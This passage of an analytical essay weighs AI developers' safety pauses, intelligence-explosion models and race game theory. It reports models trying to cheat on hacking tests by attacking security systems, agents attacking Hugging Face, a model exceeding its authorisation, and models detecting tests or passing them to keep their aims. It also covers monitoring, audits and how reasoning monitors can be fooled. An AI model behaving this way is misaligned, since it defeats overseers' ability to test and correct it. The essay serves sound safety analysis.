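In August, OpenAI for the first time paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Many of the repairs were to the systems around its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers around code that models write, and network controls meant to ensure that a single breach no longer gives access to the internet.

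OpenAI also extended its monitoring from the work it considered riskiest to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and this added cost continues after the pause ends.

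A few weeks may have been enough because OpenAI already had much of what it needed. It believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which implies the agents were running without them. This supports Shlegeris's view that companies could reduce the risk considerably by using methods they already have.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports better behaviour in the model itself. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol.

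These results compare two models, so they don't show what the pause achieved. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to several long-running projects, some of which changed the first stage of its training, so the two-week pause in August can't account for it.

OpenAI ran these comparisons itself. Outsiders helped test its defences against misuse, but for the changes made during the pause, OpenAI said only that it intended to involve external organisations. Later events are also a reason for caution. The September breach of a network filter came a month after OpenAI announced stricter network controls, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorisation, a behaviour OpenAI had praised in Astra.

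Anthropic's pause provides less evidence of how much safety a few months can add. Stopping risky training and testing prevents accidents during the pause, but that alone doesn't show that the models are any safer when work resumes.

### Faults that a short pause can't reach

A developer can repair only the faults it can find. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Automated researchers working on these faults would have no score to improve. MIRI goes further, arguing that the decisive test comes only with a system too strong to correct.

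In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause because alignment research needs strong models. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory and toy experiments. She thought this work had achieved very little, and expected research to stagnate in the same way during a pause.

Critics replied that the failure of the old approach doesn't show that the new one works, since training a chatbot to be polite may only teach it to play a nicer character. They have a point, but Belrose is also right that researchers can't test a fix on a model that doesn't exist. Her objection is strongest against an early or very long pause. A developer that pauses for three months at a late stage has a capable model to study throughout.

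A developer that repairs one model will still face new faults in the next, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a developer can pause for six months in total, this favours several short pauses, each after a large step in capability, over a single long one. But a two-month pause may be too short for even one difficult repair.

Antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, raises different objections in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a published informal exchange. Antra calls doing the science during a pause "a pipe dream", because the incentive to cheat would be so strong and politics would make it almost impossible to restart. These objections apply mainly to long, government-imposed pauses, since a company that stops for two months can restart whenever it likes.

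Antra also fears that a pause would push AI systems into treating humans as adversaries. This is speculative, but a model that can predict it will be retrained if it fails a test does have a reason to pass in order to keep its aims.

### Whether progress jumps afterwards

Belrose also worried that progress would speed up once a pause ended, because developers could use all at once the chips and ideas that had accumulated during the pause. That would cancel part of the delay and make the most dangerous stage of development go by faster.

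The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. If a developer's compute grows threefold a year, it has about 20% more after two months, 70% more after six and three times as much after twelve. A short pause therefore leaves only a small surplus, though better algorithms could add to it.

Even a small jump can matter if the pause comes too early. Suppose a developer pauses for six months now, and the surplus later shortens the most dangerous stage from six months to four. The developer gains six months of research on today's models but loses two months of research on the models that matter most. If a month of research at the dangerous stage is worth more than three months now, the pause does more harm than good. Pausing during the dangerous stage avoids most of this problem, which is another reason to pause late.

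One critic of Belrose replied that the pause was meant to give governments time to put lasting rules in place, and that nobody was proposing to remove all limits afterward. The critic agreed that a sudden jump would be more likely without such rules, and Belrose thought strong international rules very unlikely, so they mostly disagree about what would follow the pause. A single developer has some control over what follows its own pause because it can restart in stages, as OpenAI did when it ran smaller training jobs under stricter controls before resuming its largest run.

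*Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the worry that compute stored up during a slowdown could act as "dry tinder". If the slowdown collapsed, that compute could cause an intelligence explosion that a shortage would otherwise have prevented. The post replies that speed may not be a major cause of the risk, which also depends on how much people know about alignment by then. This answer is reasonable only if people learn more about alignment during the pause.

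Belrose also put the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment much lower, at 1–2%. Even a perfect pause could then reduce the risk by only one or two percentage points, compared with 45 under Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D. People who agree about the size of the jump could therefore still disagree about whether to pause.

### How a developer would know that it had worked

Before starting a repair, a developer could make success easier to recognise by writing down which fault it wants to fix and how often it occurs. To count as a success, the repair should make the fault much rarer on tests the repair team has never seen. The fault should also stay rare after further training, though Chen and colleagues haven't yet tested this with extensive reinforcement learning. The developer should also know the cause, because a fault that disappears for no clear reason may come back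 in the next model.

The most convincing evidence would come from deliberately planted faults. One team could secretly train harmful aims into several models, and an independent team would have to identify those models and remove the aims. If the independent team failed before the pause and succeeded afterwards, the developer would have learned something that applies to the system it is worried about. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team runs a test of this kind, and the team's methods fail.

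Passing ordinary tests is limited evidence that a model is safe. By a common rule of thumb, a model that passes all *n* tests could still fail at a rate of up to 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 clean tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. These estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, but the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested.

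Repeating the repair until the tests come out clean creates another problem. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes something close to this for a world in which powerful AI arrives soon. When audits find signs of misalignment, Anthropic would quickly look for a rough cause, rewind part of the training and try again. If the same failures kept returning, it would change its plans. Anthropic hypothesizes, but says it isn't certain, that a few rounds will probably produce a model without warning signs and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

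A developer that keeps trying until a model passes its audits could still end up with a misaligned one. In an invented example, two of every ten attempts produce an aligned model, six produce a misaligned model that the audits catch, and two produce a misaligned model that they miss. Getting a model that passes takes two and a half attempts on average, or five months if each takes two months, and half of the models that pass are misaligned.

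If the developer used a longer pause only to make more attempts, the share of passing models that were aligned would still be half. If it improved its audits enough to catch one of the two hidden cases, that share would rise to two-thirds, but the search would take almost seven months on average. Time spent finding faults can therefore be worth more than time spent repairing them, even if the pause looks less successful because more models fail.

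Developers can also accidentally weaken their own safety checks. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the better ways to catch a hidden plan, but it works only if training hasn't rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic has acknowledged accidentally rewarding reasoning in this way more than once, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*. After such a mistake, a drop in alarming reasoning could mean either that the model is safer or that its written reasoning no longer reflects its thinking as accurately.

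Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than fix the length of the delay in advance. That is sensible if they can tell when they have met the standard. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length and robustness of these efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. If tests can't show whether a model is safe, a company with a rival close behind will be tempted to decide that it has waited long enough.

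## Whether a lead of months decides the outcome

A developer has most reason to cut its safety work short if it believes a few months will decide who dominates the world. For that to be true, a small lead must grow into a large gap in capability, and the gap must then give the leader power over its rival. But a company might have far better AI than anyone else for half a year and gain little from it except revenue.

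### How a small lead could grow

Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The effect could be large because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, if AI systems matched human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

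According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect the winner to dominate believe that once AI systems do all the research, any lead can only grow, and at an increasing rate, so even a small lead would become unbeatable.

A lead of months won't necessarily grow just because AI systems are helping to build better AI systems. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If it gets harder faster than the AI systems get better at research, progress slows and the gap between the leader and its rivals shrinks.

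Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and both sides double the quality of their software every four and a half months. Each doubling halves the compute needed to train an equally capable model. The leader then hands all its research over to AI, and the rival does the same six months later. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the rival's, depending on what happens to the doubling time.

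| Months after the leader automates its research | Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes a third longer than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 17 | 43 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The rival stays six months behind throughout, but the amount of progress in those six months grows if doublings speed up and shrinks if they slow down. If they speed up, most of the growth in the gap happens after the first year.

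When progress is accelerating, a leader that pauses loses much of its advantage but may still stay ahead. If the leader stops for three months at month 14, its software at month 17 is 3.4 times as good as the rival's, instead of 43 times. By month 20, the leader has reached the level it would have reached at month 17 without the pause, and its software is about 12 times as good as the rival's.

Even a 43-fold gap would be temporary, because progress must eventually reach physical limits. If the leader reached such a limit at month 17, a rival on the same path would reach it at month 23. The leader would have only a few months to turn its superiority into a lasting advantage.

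The rival might not follow the same path. It would take longer if it had a sixteenth of the leader's compute, and less time if it stole the weights. Compute also multiplies the effect of better software. If the 43-fold improvement applied to running AI systems as well as training them, a side with 16 times the compute could run almost 700 times as many AI researchers.

### What the models of an explosion assume

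The 76% in the table comes from Chan and colleagues. One of them is Tom Davidson of Forethought, which has published several models of a software-driven intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, progress accelerates through better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. The basic equation is:

growth in software quality = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the current quality of the software, and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves, and λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. If AI does all the research, better software supplies more labour, so E rises in proportion to A. Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β, which researchers usually write as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β.

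Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. At those values, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, and one of those ranges runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

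The λ value of 1.40 is also odd. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, progress would still accelerate but would take about 23 months to become ten times faster.

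Other errors could bias estimates of r in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the first stage of training. They also count researchers without allowing for the possibility that one brilliant researcher achieves what any number of mediocre ones can't.

Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare a software explosion with explosions that also depend on AI improving chip technology or the whole chain of production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and an explosion involving the whole chain to spread power across many countries and industries.

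How much a lead of months matters depends heavily on whether progress comes from better software or better chips. A company can use better software in its research almost at once, but better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction, so six months is a small head start in chips.

### Whether a shortage of compute would prevent it

However many researchers there are, they need chips to run experiments. Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggesting that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor.

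Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Developers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones. But some ideas help much more at a large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. Once the algorithms are good enough for the available compute, improving them further doesn't raise capability until the developer gets more chips. A leader in that position couldn't use its new ideas yet, and a rival with as many chips could catch up.

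Training runs also take time, and the largest can last three months or more. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". In some models of an intelligence explosion, capability rises to infinity by a fixed date. Ord proves that this requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely to be possible. Progress could still be faster than exponential, so his result rules out only the most extreme explosions.

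Generation time is a useful way to judge a lead. If each generation takes three months, a rival six months behind is two generations behind. If the generation time falls to two weeks, the same six months amount to 13 generations.

Eth and Davidson respond to the worry about bottlenecks by arguing that AI could keep shortening experiments and training runs, since better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past. Developers can also improve a finished model several times without training a new one. Nobody knows how much either method would help.

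If compute turns out to be the limit, access to chips would affect the outcome more than a lead of months. An American leader would have less to fear from a Chinese rival close behind it, as long as the chip controls held.

### The evidence in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human researchers or compute. A software-driven explosion requires at least that much. In their model it happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

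return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per gain in algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on Epoch's index and put the last quantity at about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

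The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 16 points less than Opus 4.8, and at that time studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the work people do, and research needs compute as well. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, then on simple economic assumptions a fourfold gain in labour would make research as a whole only 1.6 times as productive, or about 3% per point.

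But an average over 16 points can hide a recent jump. If staff had become 1.5 times as productive over the first nine points, each of the last seven would have had to raise productivity by a further 15% for it to quadruple overall. The gain per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that the share of research work its systems did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues conclude that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

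The evidence therefore suggests that a lead in AI does not currently grow by itself, but it gives little assurance that this will remain true over the next two years.

A real acceleration could also be brief. If training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double efficiency. AI systems doing the research would make rapid progress at first, then have to wait for people to improve the other step.

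*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements that pass between organisations can make the whole field accelerate, even if no single developer could do so alone. The leader would then depend partly on its rivals' work, and its lead might not grow. If it cut itself off from them to protect its lead, it might lose the acceleration.

### From capability to power

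Suppose the gap does become very large. To dominate a rival with nuclear weapons, the leader would still have to:

1. discover a technology that changes the balance of power;
2. produce enough of it;
3. deploy it and learn to use it reliably;
4. overcome nuclear deterrence, which rests on the rival's ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack;
5. finish all this before the rival catches up, steals the weights or attacks.

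AI would probably speed up discovery most. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that it could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the ordinary speed, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. That is a serious advantage, but Kokotajlo's estimate implies that a country needs about thirty years of ordinary progress for a decisive one. A six-month lead would be that large only if technology advanced 60 times as fast as usual.

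The discoveries might also be in the wrong fields. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A country could therefore be years ahead in software but only months ahead in anything it has to build and test.

Production and deployment are harder to speed up. New weapons need physical tests, specialised materials and factories, and new technologies take time to spread through an economy. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the view that military strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, a country has. If that is right, a country with a slightly better design and fewer factories could still lose. They also point out that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive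 advantage over a rival with today's AI, but not over one whose systems are only slightly behind.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. Chan and colleagues write that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. But the rival would have its own AI for defense, which might find most of the same flaws even if it were six months behind.

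Nuclear deterrence is probably the hardest obstacle. Rendall and colleagues say AI might overcome it by finding and destroying the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or by creating a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon replies in a RAND collection that countermeasures could defeat both. AI might even make nuclear weapons easier to protect.

The leader would need to stop warheads with extraordinary reliability. Suppose a hypothetical rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average three would get through, and the leader would have only a 5% chance of stopping them all. Raising that chance to 97% would require stopping each warhead with 99.99% reliability, using a system the leader could never test under real conditions.

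But deterrence doesn't protect a country from everything. The leading country could outgrow its rival economically, manipulate the rival's officials or get inside its computer networks without giving it a clear reason to launch. These advantages could matter enormously even if they fell short of domination.

The closest historical example is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Those four years were not enough for the United States to dominate the Soviet Union. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and Moscow tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin before it had any. Soviet spies inside the American bomb programme helped Moscow catch up. The comparison is imperfect, because atomic bombs didn't help anyone design better bombs, and American leaders might have gained more had they been willing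 to threaten or start a war. But China already has a nuclear deterrent, which the Soviet Union lacked in those years.

### A rival that attacks first

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a growing lead could be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they write that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and that the first country to achieve it might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that pulls too far ahead, with cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. If they are right, a leader can't simply keep extending its lead, because a larger lead gives rivals more reason to attack.

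Rendall and colleagues are less sure that sabotage would happen or succeed. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But a government might take the risk if it could see its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when less was at stake than permanent domination by a rival.

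The rival would have to notice in time. Companies use their best models internally first, so they could automate most of their research before anyone outside knew. In the accelerating case in the table, the leader's software is five times as good as the rival's after a year, but 43 times as good five months later. The rival might have only weeks to act if it waited for clear proof, but acting sooner might start a war over research that was about to stall.

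Sabotage can affect the race without destroying a project. An attack that delayed the leader by three months would use up as much of its lead as a three-month pause, but without the safety work that a pause allows.

### When months would matter

Fear of losing a few months is most justified if AI research accelerates inside one company and the results can be used quickly. People could at least try to observe whether these conditions hold.

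| Question | Months matter most if | Months matter least if | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up its own progress? | Each new model brings a larger gain in research than the last | Gains fade as research gets harder | Research productivity before and after a company adopts a new model |
| Does research need ever more compute? | Small experiments show what will work in large models | Experiments must grow with training runs | How well results from small models hold up in large ones |
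| Do improvements stay with the leader? | Rivals can't copy or steal them | Rivals have them within weeks | How soon rivals match the leader's internal models |
| How broad is the progress? | It extends to weapons and industry | It stays within coding and mathematics | Results in engineering and laboratory science |
| How quickly can the leader use a discovery? | It needs only software | It needs new factories | The time from an AI system's design to a working product |
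| Does the rival's deterrent hold? | The leader can find or disable its weapons | Enough of them survive to retaliate | Advances in tracking submarines and missile defence |

Companies could already start to answer the questions about research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials to measure how much researchers gain from better models. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Little of this information is public, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report it.

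Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a developer can pass that threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without ever reaching it. A government that relied on scores could panic over ordinary progress or miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

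The nuclear balance would be even harder to judge, because both sides keep the relevant facts secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could look at the same developments in AI and each conclude that it would win a war.

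## Whether a close rival makes developers take more risk

Developers act on what they believe is at stake, so a lead can change how carefully they work even if it would never decide who dominates the world. Researchers have since studied Bostrom's warning that closely matched projects would sacrifice safety, using several mathematical models and at least one experiment. Most of the models support the warning when the competitors strongly dislike the idea of each other winning. The models differ on whether the leader or the follower is the bigger danger, and on whether fear of a shared disaster slows anyone down.

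### The lead divided by the enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI avoids disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

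A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to undercut it on safety.

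1. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap, which means choosing a safety level slightly below s − Δ. It can then expect about s − Δ.
3. The follower gains nothing by undercutting if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

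This matches the formula that Armstrong and his co-authors give. For a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |

The follower's safety is the leader's minus the lead. If it were any higher, the leader could take more precautions and still win.

A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If complete safety took ten months, that lead would be two months. At an enmity of 1, the leader spends two months on safety and the follower spends none. This matches the limit in the argument for pressing on, where a leader can pause for no longer than its lead. But at an enmity of 0.4, the follower spends three months on safety, so the leader spends five and still wins. A rival that would much rather lose than cause a disaster has its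 own reason to be careful, so a leader can sometimes spend longer on safety than the length of its lead and still win.

The formula gives the safest stable outcome, but others are less safe. If the follower takes no precautions and the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, neither team can do better by changing its level alone, whatever the enmity between them. A leader that expects its rival to be reckless may therefore behave as if the two were bitter enemies.

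Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

### Whether it helps to know where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In their model, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

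| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to do it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams take risks if they are close. The last row is an exception. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot, knowing both capabilities is safer than each team knowing only its own, because many teams discover that the gap is wide enough for them to relax.

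This exception matters more when luck affects who wins. In the original model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let the weaker side sometimes win. They find that public knowledge is then less dangerous than private knowledge unless small differences in performance nearly determine the winner. They also quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

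Luck seems more realistic for AI research, so publishing good measurements of the American lead over China is probably helpful on balance. But measurements that understate the lead could encourage risk-taking. A leader that believed the lowest estimates of its lead after Kimi K3's release would have had less reason to be careful.

Secrecy also makes it harder for competitors to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to maintain a slower pace. Ignorance about capabilities might lead teams to take less risk when each makes a single choice on its own, but an agreement to slow down requires each side to see what the other is doing.

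### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers won't slow down however bad the possible disaster is, because a developer that holds back still suffers the disaster when its rival goes ahead.

In Tan's model, two countries can each deploy a very powerful AI. The AI is safe with probability π and is then worth *V* to whoever deploys it first. A disaster costs each country *D*, and deployment costs *I*. If the winner takes everything:

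value of going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

value of going second = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 8 and a disaster costs 200. A country would rather go first than second if the prize is worth more than 10, but it loses on average unless the prize is worth at least 60. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 30, going first is worth −24 and going second −40, so both countries rush to deploy even though each expects a loss. If a disaster cost 1,000 instead, the prize would have to reach 260 to justify the risk, but each country would still want to go first if the prize were above 10.

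This result depends on the rival being certain to deploy and its AI being exactly as likely to be safe. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival goes ahead, waiting is worth −20 in the example, which is better than −24. The size of the disaster then matters again, because holding back makes a disaster less likely. Tan's model therefore describes what happens if premise 3 of the argument for pressing on is true, but it can't show that the premise is true.

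The incentive to rush is even stronger for a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If the country in the example believes that its rival's AI would be only 70% safe, going second is worth −60. It would then rather deploy an AI that brings it no benefit, at −48, than let the rival go first. A country that fears disaster more has more reason to hurry, as long as it trusts itself more than its rival. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though the three companies can't all be the safest.

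Tan proposes making developers liable for disasters or giving the runner-up part of the prize. In the first version of the example, where both AIs are equally safe, the runner-up's share would have to be about 45% to close the suicide region. Aschenbrenner also hoped to offer China a share of the benefits, though probably far less than 45%.

Fear plays a larger role in other models. Tan describes one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two countries decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as Gan summarises it, a high enough risk rules out racing forever. The timing of the choice probably explains much of this disagreement with Tan. A country still choosing its pace can hope to influence its rival, whereas the countries in Tan's model assume that their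 rival is about to deploy.

### How fast three competing companies would go

In a model published in November 2026, Gan tries to estimate the effect of competition in months. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research that makes AI more capable. Doing more of this research helps a company finish sooner and improves its chance of winning the market, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

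| | Share of compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row consists of assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusts how much finishing early matters until racing companies choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The other two rows are the model's results and show how much slower the same companies would go if they all had to follow the same rule.

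A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the shared hazard by enough. Over the whole period that hazard adds up to about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The required reduction is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the three racing companies require a risk reduction of about 0.083 to accept a month of delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of only 0.0025 would be enough to justify the same month, because the rule includes the whole risk and gives no weight to which company wins.

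Of the 0.083, competition for the prize accounts for 0.075, each company's disregard for the harm to the others for 0.005, and impatience for 0.0025. Gan calculated competition's part as whatever was needed to explain the assumed speed, so its size is not independent evidence that competition matters most. Competition explains a smaller share of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, 65% on average. The share is 91% if Gan removes competition first and 39% if he removes it second. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

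In this scenario, a company that finishes three months after two evenly matched rivals still has a 29% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together. By Gan's formula, it should accept that delay if doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. It keeps racing because merely slowing its own research for three months lowers the shared risk by no more than that. A pause that repaired a serious fault might lower the risk much more.

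One careful company has only limited influence on the other two. If it adopts the very slow pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. This supports the employees who want companies to slow down together, but it also contradicts the claim that a company slowing down alone achieves nothing.

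Gan also finds that ideal openness would slow companies to the pace of the common rule. If everyone published every finding at once, no company could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about evenly matched teams, because in their model a team can always break a tie by dropping precautions. Real openness is probably closer to their case, since companies would publish late and keep their best ideas to themselves, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish.

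### Safety improvements that lead to more speed

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race. It could still lead companies to do more safety work, but they would use some of the benefit to go faster. If every company raised safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The chance of catastrophe would be 4% with the same safety work under a common rule.

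A safety improvement can raise the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that choose when to use a dangerous technology and how powerful a version to use. If the states are avoiding the most dangerous versions, they may start using them once an improvement makes those versions somewhat safer.

For example, a state might use a weak system with a 5% chance of disaster because a stronger one has a 40% chance. Researchers then cut the stronger system's risk to 20%. If the state decides the stronger system is now worth the risk and switches to it, the risk it takes rises from 5% to 20%. The researchers' work would make people safer only if it cut the stronger system's risk below 5%.

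Safety research is still worth doing, because once states use the most powerful version anyway, any further safety improvement lowers the risk. The danger is greatest when a developer is restrained mainly by fear. In *AI 2027*, for example, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear and the company carries on. A leader that makes a partial repair during a pause should therefore decide beforehand what it will not do afterwards.

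### What people did in an experiment

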